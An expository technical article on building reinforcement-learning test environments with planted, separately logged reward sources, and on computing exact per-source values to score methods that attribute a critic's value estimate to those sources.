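# Testing value attributions in environments with planted reward sources

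## What a value attribution claims and how planting rewards can test it

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each time step the agent is in some *state* (a position in a maze, say, or the current frame of a video game) and picks an *action*. The environment then moves it to a new state and gives it a *reward*, a number that can be positive, negative or zero. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

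Most algorithms count later rewards for less. They multiply a reward that arrives n steps from now by γⁿ, where the *discount factor* γ usually lies a little below 1. The *value* of a state is the discounted reward that the agent collects on average from that state onward, if it keeps to a given policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \text{average of } \left(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots\right)$$

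Here r₀ is the reward for the first move from s, r₁ is the reward for the second, and so on. The average is over all possible sequences of moves and rewards from s under π, each weighted by its probability.

The *Q-value*, Q(s, a), is the same quantity when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The exact values are seldom available, so agents learn a function, usually a neural network, that estimates them. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the common actor-critic design, in which the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. *Critic* is a convenient name for any learned function that estimates future reward as a single number, including the Q-networks of agents that have no separate actor.

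A *value attribution* is a claim about how much of a critic's estimate is due to each *reward source*, a distinct kind of event that gives reward, such as picking up a coin or hitting a cliff. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) shows why such a claim is useful, with the example of a drone that has two paths. One leads to a treasure chest worth 4 points and the other passes four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are nearly equal, at 3.26 for the chest and 3.52 for the coins, and they don't show that the first path gives one large reward at the end while the second gives several small ones earlier.

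The mixing happens during training. Critics mostly learn by *bootstrapping*: after each step, the algorithm moves the old estimate toward the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

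where the learning rate α controls how far the estimate moves. The term for the next state already contains the rewards that lie beyond it, and it enters the sum as a plain number with no labels attached.

### The two-route task

A very small environment makes this concrete. An agent starts at S and can take either of two routes to the end. The long route goes from S to A for no reward, from A to B past a coin worth 4, and from B to the end, where there is a gem worth 10. The short route goes from S to C for no reward and from C straight to the end and its gem, again worth 10. Every move succeeds, and the discount factor is 0.9. From S, the two routes are worth:

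- long route: 0 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.9² × 10 = 3.6 + 8.1 = 11.7
- short route: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.0

3.6 of the long route's value comes from the coin and 8.1 from the gem, while all 9.0 of the short route's value comes from the gem. Each amount is a *source value*, the expected discounted reward from one source alone under a stated policy. Source values add up to the total value.

Suppose a critic's estimates start at zero everywhere, the agent walks the long route three times, and each update sets the estimate to its target.

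| After walk | Estimate at S | Estimate at A | Estimate at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 13 | 10 |

After the second walk, the estimate at S is 3.6, all of it from the coin, because the gem's reward has only reached A. After the third, it is 11.7, the correct value. The update multiplied 13 by 0.9 without recording that the 13 was made up of 4 from the coin and 9 from the gem. A coin worth 13 between A and B, with no gem on the route, would also have produced 11.7 at S. Towers and colleagues make the general point that you can add up a list of expected rewards to get the Q-value but can't recover the list from the Q-value.

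A correct attribution of the 11.7 is therefore 3.6 from the coin and 8.1 from the gem. Splitting the total in proportion to the rewards' face values, 4 and 10, gives the coin about 3.3 and the gem about 8.4. This is wrong because it ignores the extra discounting on the gem, which arrives a step later than the coin. It still seems plausible, since the amounts add up and the gem correctly gets the larger share. The error is small only because the route is short. If the gem were twenty steps further away, the true amounts would be 3.6 for the coin and about 1.0 for the gem, but the proportional split would still give the gem most of the credit.

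A worse mistake, and an easier one to make, is to explain the agent's choice of route by the largest source of that route's value. The agent takes the long route for the coin, even though the gem accounts for 69% of the route's value. Both routes end in a gem, and the short route reaches it sooner. Compared with the short route, the long route gains 3.6 from the coin and loses 0.9 on the gem, for a net advantage of 2.7. Without the coin, the long route would be worth 8.1, less than the short route's 9.0. Saulières lists this kind of comparison, between two actions for each type of reward, as a *reward difference explanation*.

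### The methods open to test

The most direct way to get source values is to keep the sources separate from the start. In reward decomposition, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) presents it, the agent receives one reward per type at each step and learns a separate Q-value for each type. This requires labelled rewards during training, so it doesn't help with a critic already trained on the total reward. Several other kinds of method don't need labels, but their results need more interpretation before anyone can read them as amounts of coin and gem.

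*Probes* are small models that extract information from a network's hidden activations, the numbers its inner layers compute while producing an output. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the simplest kind, a linear classifier that predicts a concept from the activations. In the two-route task, a probe might try to predict the coin's 3.6. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to estimate from a language model's activations whether the model would answer correctly, and found that fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough. They then zeroed out the top 1% in one layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while zeroing out random neurons barely changed it. They call this causal evidence preliminary. Their setting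 also rewards only a correct answer, so the probe estimates a total value without having to divide it among reward sources, as value attribution requires.

Perturbation methods alter part of the input and measure how the output changes. Gradient methods calculate the output's sensitivity to each part directly. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) blurs one region of a game screen at a time and scores the region by the squared change, so signs of danger and signs of reward are both highlighted. *Understanding RL Vision* keeps the direction of each effect, so it can distinguish objects in the video game CoinRun that raise the critic's estimate from those that lower it. Both results concern what is on the screen, and it takes an extra assumption to infer that value attributed to a coin's pixels comes from the coin's reward. In the two-route task, blurring the coin may remove the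 critic's only cue that the agent is on the long route, which would also change part of the value that comes from the gem. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, add that each output of a Q-network encodes both how good the state is and how good the action is, so a highlighted region could matter for either reason.

A different approach is to learn a map of the states the agent can expect to visit. Saulières describes one by Yau and colleagues for a simulated taxi, which colours the squares the taxi is likely to reach, more strongly where confidence is higher. If the map includes discounting and the rewards are known, each source's value is easy to calculate by multiplying expected visits by reward. For example, 0.9 expected coin pickups, after discounting, at 4 points each give the coins a value of 3.6. According to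 Towers and colleagues, nobody had shown as of 2024 that decomposition by states scales to complex environments.

Their own proposal is to decompose the value by time step. Instead of the single number, the network outputs a list: the expected reward now, at the next step, at the one after, and so on, with a final entry for everything later. At S the list would be 0, 3.6, 8.1 for the long route and 0, 9.0 for the short one. Anyone who knows the layout can identify the source behind each entry, because no step in this task gives reward from more than one source. If a coin and a gem could give reward on the same step, the entry would combine them. In their experiments on three Atari games, Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents to produce the list, so strictly speaking it describes the retrained network rather than the original critic, although the new totals came close to the old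 ones.

Tracing to training data identifies the past experience that shaped the network. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu and Wu, 2025) introduced the approach for agents that collect their own data as they learn, but scored only the records in the most recent batch. This is a serious restriction, because removing one record changes the next update, and the altered policy then collects different data. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) follows the effect across later rounds of training. In its simulated moon landing, some records that looked harmful at first helped in the long run. The paper also compares its scores with the results of retraining without some of the data. The rank correlation was about 0.19 on one simulated robot and 0.22 on another, against 0.06 and 0.14 for a simpler method, which is an improvement but still a weak match. These scores measure influence on the policy's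 performance. To get a value attribution, one would have to trace the critic's estimate instead and group the records by the source of their reward. A designer who controls training can avoid some of this reconstruction by keeping a *provenance record*, a per-source account of which rewards the critic's current values came from.

### Why plant the rewards

With an ordinary trained agent, researchers usually have nothing to check these attributions against. The training log records only the total reward at each step, and in a game of any size nobody can work out the expected future reward from each source by hand. Researchers therefore tend to judge an explanation by whether it makes sense. Towers and colleagues, for example, found that their agent's expected rewards in Space Invaders came every 8 or 9 steps. As they noted, this fits a game in which the player can only shoot periodically.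 This kind of check would have caught a badly wrong timing, but the proportional split of the 11.7 would also pass it.

Watching the agent doesn't show which rewards the critic's estimate reflects either. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) reports that, in small gridworlds with a known true reward, the learned reward functions differed substantially from the true one, yet policies trained on either earned almost identical returns. Similarly, any critic that rates the long route above the short one sends the agent past the coin, whatever mixture of coin and gem its estimate reflects.

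A *planted source* is a reward source that the designer placed and logged, so the designer knows how much it contributes to each reward. In the two-route task, the designer knows that the coin gives a reward of 4 between A and B and none elsewhere, and can use this and the policy to compute the 3.6 exactly. An attribution of 3.3 is therefore off by 0.3, even if it seems plausible.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution methods could find the planted cause of a behaviour. He used a few supervised examples to teach a small language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the nonsense token "QZXBT", then strengthened the habit with a bonus reward on some early responses. The boosted responses were the known answer. In an earlier, closely matched setup, retraining without the boosted responses had weakened the habit on all three random seeds,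 while removing an equal number of other responses had made no difference, so the planted cause was real. The attribution methods scored more than four times chance. But ranking the training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the habit, matched or beat the best attribution method on two of the three seeds. The known answer made it possible to score the methods, and the gradient ranking showed that beating chance was not enough to call them successful. Nautiyal traced a behaviour rather than a value, so value attributions could fare better or worse.

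The designer of a planted test first builds an environment whose reward sources a method could in principle tell apart, then computes the reference decomposition, the list of source values against which to score an attribution. The critic may have learned something other than these values, so it needs checking before a mismatch is blamed on the method. The next step is to add controls, including decoys, which look like reward sources but give no reward, and twin environments, which differ in their true sources but are the same in everything the method is allowed to see. Scoring the attribution and tracing its errors is worthwhile only after these steps. Moves that earn no reward themselves, such as the move from S to A, need a separate test because the agent can't reach the coin without them. Finally, the designer tests whether a person or a language model can use the explanation, for instance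 to predict which way the agent will go once the coin is gone.

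## Designing an environment with planted reward sources

The two-route task is a useful illustration but would make a poor test, because simple rules can give the right answers without using the critic. Always choosing the largest reward would correctly identify the gem as the main source of the 11.7, and always choosing the nearest reward would correctly identify the coin as the reason for taking the long route. Much of the work of designing a planted environment goes into making such rules fail.

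### Choosing the sources

The designer first chooses the number of sources. Attributions are commonly required to pass the *sum check*, which tests whether the attributed amounts add up to the critic's output. If there are only two sources, a method that passes this check has only one amount to get right, because the other is whatever remains. For example, once it gives the coin 3.6, the gem must get the remaining 8.1. Adding a third source means the method has to get two amounts right. Each extra source also adds combinations for the designer to train and check, so three or four is a sensible start.

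The next choice is whether two sources can give reward on the same step. If a coin and a gem always give reward together, the agent receives 14 each time, and a method that uses only the total cannot tell 4 plus 10 from 7 plus 7 except by luck. Some overlap is still useful because it exposes methods that only sort rewards by time step, but the sources also need to give reward separately. If one episode gives 14 for both and another gives 10 for the gem alone, the coin must be worth 4. The synthetic environment in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) has one to four reward components and lets the experimenter adjust their overlap by setting their correlation.

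At least two sources should give rewards of the same size. If every source had a different size, the size would identify the source, since any reward of 4 would have to come from a coin. Preprocessing must also preserve these sizes. Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, clip all rewards in their Atari games to between 0 and 1. With that clipping, the critic would receive 1 for both the coin's 4 and the gem's 10, and the correct amounts at S would be 0.9 and 0.81 instead of 3.6 and 8.1.

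A single hazard among several treats is easy to identify from its sign, so a test with penalties needs at least two hazards. Penalties also create states in which gains and losses nearly cancel. If a gem contributes 10 and a hazard −9, the total is 1, and any method that reports contributions as percentages of the total would have to give the gem 1,000%.

If a planted reward is too far away, discounting makes its contribution too small to be worth scoring. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 contributes only 1.2 after twenty steps, and much further away the true amount is smaller than the critic's own error. The size of the reward shouldn't depend on time, or size and distance will change together. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which uses small grids to study the advantage of giving an agent memory, reduces the reward for success steadily with time, to 0.1 at the last of 32 steps.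 This is a reasonable way to encourage speed, but it is unhelpful for testing value attributions.

A gem that gives a reward of 10 one time in ten is worth as much on average as a coin that always gives 1. The value of the start state depends on when the agent learns whether the gem is there. If the agent can see this from the start, there are two possible start states with different values, and neither value equals the average. If chance decides only when the agent arrives at the gem's location, there is one start state, and its value takes the odds into account.

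A decoy can be very simple. The grids in *Memory or a Clock?* contain a red ball as the goal and a green key as a distractor. Decoys should be harmless as well as worthless, which is easy to get wrong. *ARM-FM* (2025) shows a generated task that a distractor object can make unsolvable. An agent that touches such an object loses its future reward, so the critic's estimate should be lower near it, and a method that attributes negative value to the object is correct.

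Objects such as keys give no reward themselves, but the agent needs them to get reward. Their source value is zero, like that of decoys, so the log should list them separately from decoys.

Finally, the state must include whatever future rewards depend on. If the agent earns a reward for gold only when it brings the gold home, the critic's input must include whether the agent is carrying gold, or the critic will give the same estimate either way. In *Memory or a Clock?* the agent's input covers only the 5 × 5 area in front of it, and the ball is often out of view. When it is, a critic without memory could learn only an average over the places where the ball might be.

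### Logging each source while training on the total

The simplest log is a list of rewards that the environment produces at every step, with one entry per source. In the two-route task, the move past the coin would produce (4, 0) and the last move (0, 10). The designer saves the lists and passes only their sums, 4 and 10, to the agent and its critic.

Software for this already exists in multi-objective reinforcement learning, the study of agents with several competing goals. *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Felten, Alegre and colleagues, 2023) presented the MO-Gymnasium library, which has more than 20 environments that return rewards as lists. The library also has wrappers, pieces of code that sit between the environment and the agent. Its *Wrappers* page describes LinearReward, which replaces the list with a weighted sum, and MORecordEpisodeStatistics,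 which records each entry's total and discounted total for an episode. *MO-Playground* (2026) is a suite of robot tasks that runs on graphics processors, which helps when a design needs many training runs. It has a similar wrapper for training on the weighted sum.

The recording wrapper has to go inside the summing wrapper, because the individual rewards can't be recovered from their sum. The recording wrapper's discount factor is 1 by default. Unless the designer changes it to the critic's 0.9, the log records a walk along the long route as 4 and 10 instead of 3.6 and 8.1. With the weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 used in the example code in MO-Gymnasium's documentation, the critic trains on 80% of the first reward and 20% of each of the others, so the logged rewards need the same scaling. Checking at every step that the scaled rewards add up to the reward the agent received catches most of these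 errors.

### Shortcuts and a factorial design

Graph neural networks take a set of linked points as input. To test methods for explaining these networks, researchers plant a small pattern, or motif, that determines the correct output, and check whether the method finds it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) relays several pitfalls of this approach in connection with work by Faber and colleagues. One is that a trivial explanation, such as the nearest points, can score well without reflecting how the network works. Another is that the network may use one answer as its default and respond only to evidence for the other, which leaves nothing in the input to explain the default. Similarly, because both routes in the two-route task end in a gem, a critic could learn most of the gem's contribution as a constant, without responding to any gem on the screen, unless some episodes have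 no gem.

In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber et al. (2021) found that although the planted motif in their example was a house, its square or triangle alone also led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. A method that picked out only the triangle would therefore be penalized for giving a more compact explanation. The equivalent mistake here is to put every coin on a distinctive patch of floor. The critic can then use either the coin or the floor to predict the reward, so an attribution to the floor may be accurate.

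Testing for shortcuts based on size, distance and frequency calls for a *factorial design*, which includes every combination of these factors. For example, an agent in a straight corridor has no choice of route, so its policy can't differ between versions. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gem that gives a reward of 4 with probability 0.5 after three steps of discounting has a source value of 0.5 × 0.9³ × 4 ≈ 1.46. The coin's reward is either larger or smaller than the gem's, nearer or further away, and more or less frequent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells.

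| Coin's size | Steps of discounting | Probability of paying | Coin's source value | Larger contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 7.20 | coin |
| 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.80 | coin |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | 4.72 | coin |
| 8 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.18 | gem |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 | coin |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | gem |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1.18 | gem |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | gem |

Even in this balanced design, a method could score 75% on "which source contributes more?" by following a single shortcut. Always naming the larger reward gets six of the eight cells right, as does always naming the nearer one or always naming the more frequent one.

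The amounts are much harder to fake. If everything else is fixed, moving the coin from one step of discounting to five must reduce its amount to 66% (0.9⁴) of the original, while a rule based on size would leave the amount unchanged. Reducing the coin's probability from 1 to 0.25 must divide its amount by four.

Adding sign as a fourth factor gives 16 cells, and allowing the coin and gem to give reward on the same step gives 32. With ten random seeds per cell, the basic design requires 80 trained critics and the largest requires 320. Training that many takes little compute in a corridor but not in a video game. The designer can also swap the colours of the coin and gem in half the seeds, which guards against reliance on appearance without adding cells.

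### Games, grids and generated tasks

Some video games already have several reward sources. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses Seaquest, where a submarine scores by shooting sharks and rescuing divers, and Hero, where the player scores by shooting bats and rescuing people. Critics trained on such games are closer to the ones people want explained, but the exact value of each source cannot be obtained. The games also have their own shortcuts. In Seaquest, the submarine completes its rescues near the surface and shoots sharks further down, so a method that responded only to depth would seem to have separated the two sources.

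In a purpose-built grid, the designer can compute the values exactly and remove a coin while keeping the state valid. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes the same case for synthetic data in general. Removing a feature from natural data usually means replacing it with an estimate, which may produce inputs unlike any in training. However, the critic for a small grid may be too simple to represent the critics that matter.

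*XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) offers variety, with generated sets of up to three million grid tasks. Its generator starts from a goal and works backwards, adding rules that turn some objects into others until it reaches the objects to place on the grid. It then adds distractor objects, which no rule uses, and distractor rules, which never produce anything useful. Object positions change at every reset, so a method can't rely on one layout. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the exact sequence of subgoals is computable for every task, which provides an answer key for the intermediate steps. However, each task gives only one reward, at the end of the episode, so a designer would have to add other reward sources.

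MO-Gymnasium's tasks come with their reward lists ready, but an entry in the list is not always one source. The reward definitions that Felten and colleagues give show several problems:

| Task | What pays | Problem for a planted test |
|---|---|---|
| deep-sea-treasure | treasure; −1 per step | only one negative source, identifiable by its sign |
| resource-gathering | gold and gem on return home; −1 for death by an enemy | an agent carrying both receives both rewards at once |
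| four-room | three types of item, +1 each; the goal adds 1 to all three entries | the goal is a fourth source, hidden in the other three |
| minecart | two ores on return to base; fuel costs | the fuel entry merges idling, accelerating and mining |
| fishwood | wood with 90% probability, fish with 10% | only two states, so little distance to vary |
| mo-supermario | progress, time, death, coins, enemies | too many states for exact source values |

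Four-room is probably the best starting point, once the designer gives the goal its own entry in the reward vector. It has three kinds of collectable item in a moderately sized grid, and the weights in LinearReward make it easy to change how much reward each kind gives. The robot tasks are less suitable because entries such as speed and energy use contribute to the reward together on every step.

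### Synthetic Monitoring Environments

Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, go further in controlling the environment. They generate an unlimited supply of tasks in which the experimenter knows the best action in every state. States and actions are both lists of numbers between 0 and 1, and the next state is

$$s_{t+1} = \psi(s_t + a_t W + b)$$

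where W and b are fixed random weights and ψ folds each result back into the range from 0 to 1 along a zigzag. The folding keeps evenly spread states evenly spread, so the task doesn't shrink to a small corner of the range. Before any training, Pleiss and colleagues also generate a random network that turns each state into an action, and they make this network the optimal policy. More layers make it harder to learn.

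The reward depends on e, the average difference between the agent's action and the optimal one:

$$r = \max(0,\ 1 - 4e)$$

A perfect action earns 1, an error of 0.1 earns 0.6, and an error of 0.25 or more earns nothing. The 0.25 cut-off equals the average error of an agent that always picks the middle of the range. Because the best possible reward is always 1, the experimenter knows the exact *regret* (the reward lost by not acting optimally) at every step. For example, an error of 0.1 gives a regret of 0.4.

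Six settings can be changed independently: the number of state variables, the number of action variables, how often the environment gives rewards, how good an action must be to earn a reward, how bad it must be to end the episode, and the complexity of the optimal policy. Pleiss and colleagues varied these settings for three standard algorithms, with ten seeds each. PPO performed best when rewards came in infrequent batches, while TD3 did very well in simple settings but deteriorated fastest as the number of variables grew. Pleiss and colleagues present these runs mainly as a check that the environments behave as intended.

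These environments can't test value attributions as they stand, because all reward comes from closeness to the optimal action rather than from separate sources. Under the optimal policy every step has a reward of 1, so when the environment gives reward at each step, all states with the same number of steps left have the same value, and there is nothing to divide among sources. A designer could treat the error in each action variable as its own penalty, but the penalties would all fall on the same step, and they would no longer sum to the total loss of reward whenever the reward hit zero. Knowing the optimal policy also doesn't give each source's value under the policy an agent has learned. The part of these environments worth copying is their independent settings.

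### Why a learned split is not an answer key

When an environment provides only a total reward, it's tempting to let an algorithm find the sources. Grimm and Singh point out that endlessly many splits add up to the same total, including one that gives every part an equal share and one that puts everything in the first part. To choose among them, they look for parts that are *independently obtainable*, so that an agent pursuing one part collects little of the others. One network divides each reward among the parts, other networks learn a policy for pursuing each part, and training maximizes, in its unweighted form,

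$$J = \sum_i U_i^{\pi_i} - \sum_{i \neq j} U_i^{\pi_j}$$

where U with subscript i and superscript πⱼ is the discounted amount of part i that an agent pursuing part j can expect to collect.

In a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner, a split into four parts gave each corner its own part. With three parts, the two top corners shared one, and with two, each part covered half the grid. The result therefore depends on how many parts the experimenter chooses. Some runs also got stuck early in training, including one that put all four corners into a single part. In three Atari games, the parts mostly corresponded to where on the screen the agent earned the reward.

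This can't replace a log, because the objective measures how independent the parts are and doesn't take into account which event caused a reward. In the two-route task, suppose each route has its own gem, so the network can treat the two gems differently. If one part is the coin and the other is both gems, J is 3.6 + 9.0 − 8.1 = 4.5. The coin-seeker collects 3.6 from the coin and the gem-seeker collects 9.0 on the short route, but the 8.1 that the coin-seeker gets from a gem on the way is subtracted. If each part is instead everything on one route, there is no overlap and J is 11.7 + 9.0 = 20.7. Training would therefore favour the split by route, which doesn't show how much of the 11.7 comes from the coin.

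Lin and colleagues split the reward into parts and learn a distribution of future reward for each. Their split of Seaquest looks convincing, with one part dominating near the surface and the other when the submarine shoots sharks. But they call the individual sub-rewards arbitrary, and the parts only roughly add up to the real reward. A planted test could evaluate learned splits like these, but using them to score other methods would be circular.

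In *TalkToAgent* (2025), by contrast, a language model reads the reward function's code and rewrites it to return each component. Since the code determines the reward, this can produce a log of the actual reward components. The designer still has to check that the components add up to the total reward on every step and that no component combines two sources.

### Adding a source to an existing environment

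A designer who wants a realistic agent can also take an existing environment and a trained agent, add one source with a known reward, log it separately and continue training. The answer key is then partial, with one amount for the new source and one for everything else. Grimm and Singh made a related change to three Atari games so that the agent received reward only while it was in a chosen part of the screen. They wanted to see whether policies learned on the original game still helped, but the same kind of rule could add a reward.

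Comparing the critic's estimates before and after adding a source can give the wrong value for that source, because the agent may change its policy in response. If the two-route task starts without its coin, adding the coin makes the agent switch from the short route to the long one, so the estimate rises by only the net advantage of 2.7 instead of the coin's 3.6. Logging the coin's rewards directly avoids this error. Freezing the policy would also work, since adding the coin raises the value by exactly 3.6 if the agent always takes the long route. Training a second copy of the agent for the same extra time without the new source shows how far the estimates would have drifted anyway.

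The agent has to encounter each source during training, whether the source is new or original. An agent that tries the short route first may settle on it and never pass the coin. The coin's source value on the long route is still 3.6, but the critic has had no chance to learn it, so an attribution of zero might describe the critic correctly. The designer should therefore count how often each source gives a reward during training. Summing the rewards isn't enough, because a gain and a loss in the same entry can cancel.

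Running a random policy before training can reveal sources that an untrained agent would rarely reach. In *Memory or a Clock?*, a random policy succeeded on 14.1% of the test maps, so an untrained agent should find the ball fairly quickly. If a random policy reached a source in only 1% of episodes, it would have about a 5% chance of never reaching it in 300 episodes.

Early encounters may not be enough either, since many algorithms train on a store of recent experience. Grimm and Singh's store held 100,000 steps out of a training run of 10 million, so a coin that the agent stopped visiting would eventually disappear from the data. The designer should count encounters with each source in the final store as well as over the whole run. If a source is missing, the designer can start some episodes next to it or occasionally force the agent to take the route to it. Some critics estimate the value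 of whatever behaviour produced their data, so their reference decomposition has to include these forced trips.

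## Computing the true contribution of each source

The log records the reward from each source at every step, but a source value measures future reward, so it also depends on how the agent will behave. If the policy is fixed and the environment is small, the designer can compute every source value exactly by solving a set of linear equations.

Let P be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that one step under the policy leads from state s to state s′. Let r_c be the list of average rewards that source c gives on the step out of each state. The value of source c in a state is the reward c gives on that step, plus the discounted value of c in the next state:

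$$V_c = r_c + \gamma P V_c$$

Moving both V_c terms to the left gives (I − γP)V_c = r_c, where I is the identity matrix, and so

$$V_c = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} r_c$$

The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1. The end of the episode needs no row, because no reward follows it.

On the long route of the two-route task, the states are S, A and B, the coin gives its 4 on the step out of A, and the discount factor is 0.9. The coin's values are therefore

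$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9 & 0.81\\ 0 & 1 & 0.9\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0\\ 4\\ 0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3.6\\ 4\\ 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix contains the expected number of discounted visits to each state. Its top row is for an agent starting at S, which makes 1 discounted visit to S, 0.9 to A and 0.81 to B. Replacing the reward list with (0, 0, 10) gives the gem's contribution to the value of each state, which is 8.1 at S, 9 at A and 10 at B.

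The source values add up to the total because the same matrix multiplies every source's rewards:

$$\sum_c V_c = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}\sum_c r_c = (I-\gamma P)^{-1}\, r = V$$

This holds for any policy, as long as the agent's reward is the sum of the sources' rewards. It fails if the environment caps the total. Suppose a coin and a gem together give 14 reward on the same step, and the cap is 10. The agent receives 10, and nothing in the environment determines which source the missing 4 should be subtracted from.

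Expanding the inverse as a series also gives V_c = r_c + γP r_c + γ²P² r_c + …, where each term is the contribution of source c at one future step. The designer can use these terms to score methods that split value by time step, such as the one by Towers and colleagues.

Explaining a choice also requires the source values of the action the agent rejected. These come from one extra step of calculation:

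$$Q_c(s,a) = r_c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_c(s')$$

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′.

The number of states limits exact calculation, and it doubles with each item that disappears after the agent collects it. A 10 × 10 grid with four such items has up to 100 × 2⁴ = 1,600 states, and a laptop can solve that many equations in seconds. With twenty items there are about 105 million states, and solving the equations directly is no longer practical.

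### Estimating source values from rollouts

In larger environments, the designer can estimate source values from many *rollouts*, which are runs of the policy from a chosen state to the end of the episode. For each rollout, the designer adds up the discounted rewards logged from each source to get one return per source. The average of a source's returns across rollouts estimates its value.

The standard error of a source's average return is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the source's return and n is the number of rollouts. Suppose an agent ends up at a gem worth 10 half the time and at a coin worth 10 the other half, with no discounting. Each source's return is either 0 or 10, so its standard deviation is 5, and reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes (5/0.1)² = 2,500 rollouts. Halving it to 0.05 takes 10,000. The total return is always 10, so a designer who chose n based only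 on the spread of the total would wrongly conclude that one rollout is enough.

Rare sources take the most rollouts to measure. A reward of 100 that occurs once in a thousand rollouts has an average of 0.1 per rollout and a standard deviation of about 3.2. Estimating that average to within 10% takes about 100,000 rollouts.

The same rollouts can be used for every source, but each test state needs its own set, so 100 test states at 2,500 rollouts each require 250,000 rollouts. If the episodes are very long, the designer can cut them short without losing much accuracy. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its face value.

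The sum check can't detect sampling error here. The sources' returns add up to the total return in every rollout, so their averages add up to the average total return, even after only three rollouts.

### Why the policy comes first

Neither calculation can start until the designer has chosen a policy, and different policies give different answers for the same state. In the two-route task, the values at S are:

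| Policy | Coin | Gem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: always takes the long route | 3.60 | 8.10 | 11.70 |
| Exploring: acts at random one time in five | 3.24 | 8.19 | 11.43 |
| Earlier in training: always takes the short route | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

The exploring agent takes the short route 10% of the time, so it misses some coins but reaches the gem sooner. An attribution of 3.24 to the coin is correct for this agent but off by 0.36 for the greedy agent.

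The reference should use the policy whose value the critic is supposed to estimate. The training algorithm determines which policy that is, and it may not be the one the agent follows after training. A critic that learns from stored experience may lag behind its target and partly reflect earlier policies. A provenance record can help detect this lag, but it is an error in the critic and doesn't change the reference.

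A less obvious problem is that ties between optimal policies can leave a source without a single correct value. If the coin were worth 1 instead of 4, the long route would be worth 0.9 + 8.1 = 9.0, the same as the short route. Both routes would be optimal, but the coin's source value would be 0.9 on the long route and 0 on the short one. The designer should therefore change the rewards until one action is clearly best in each state.

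### Three ways to learn the components

Reward decomposition trains the critic to estimate the source values itself, using the labelled rewards. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compared three ways of doing this. All three keep a separate estimate for each source c and update it after every step:

$$Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_c(s,a) + \alpha\left(r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')\right)$$

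The only difference is the choice of a′, the action assumed to come next.

| Rule | Next action a′ | What the components converge to |
|---|---|---|
| drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) | the action with the highest total over all sources | source values under the optimal policy |
| drSARSA | the action the agent takes next, including random ones | source values under the exploring policy |
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | a separate action for each source, the best one for that source alone | the most each source could give an agent that pursued nothing else |

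Suppose a move leads into S and the estimates at S are already correct, so that the long route is worth 3.6 in coin and 8.1 in gem and the short route is worth 0 and 9.0. drQ chooses the long route because its total is higher (11.7 against 9.0), and uses that route's values for both sources, 3.6 for the coin and 8.1 for the gem. drSARSA uses the values of whichever route the agent takes, so over many visits the exploring agent's components average 3.24 for the coin and 8.19 for the gem.

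HRA updates the coin's component as if the agent will take the long route, and the gem's as if it will take the short route. This gives values of 3.6 for the coin and 9.0 for the gem, a total of 12.6. Each value is correct for an agent that maximizes reward from that source alone, but no agent can collect 12.6 from S, because taking the long route for the coin delays the gem. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that HRA generally overestimates the true values, and that an agent acting on its totals can perform arbitrarily badly even after unlimited training.

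If one policy is best for every source, HRA's components are correct. An environment can therefore expose the error only if its sources compete, as the coin and gem do at S. Sources placed far apart can still compete for the agent's time.

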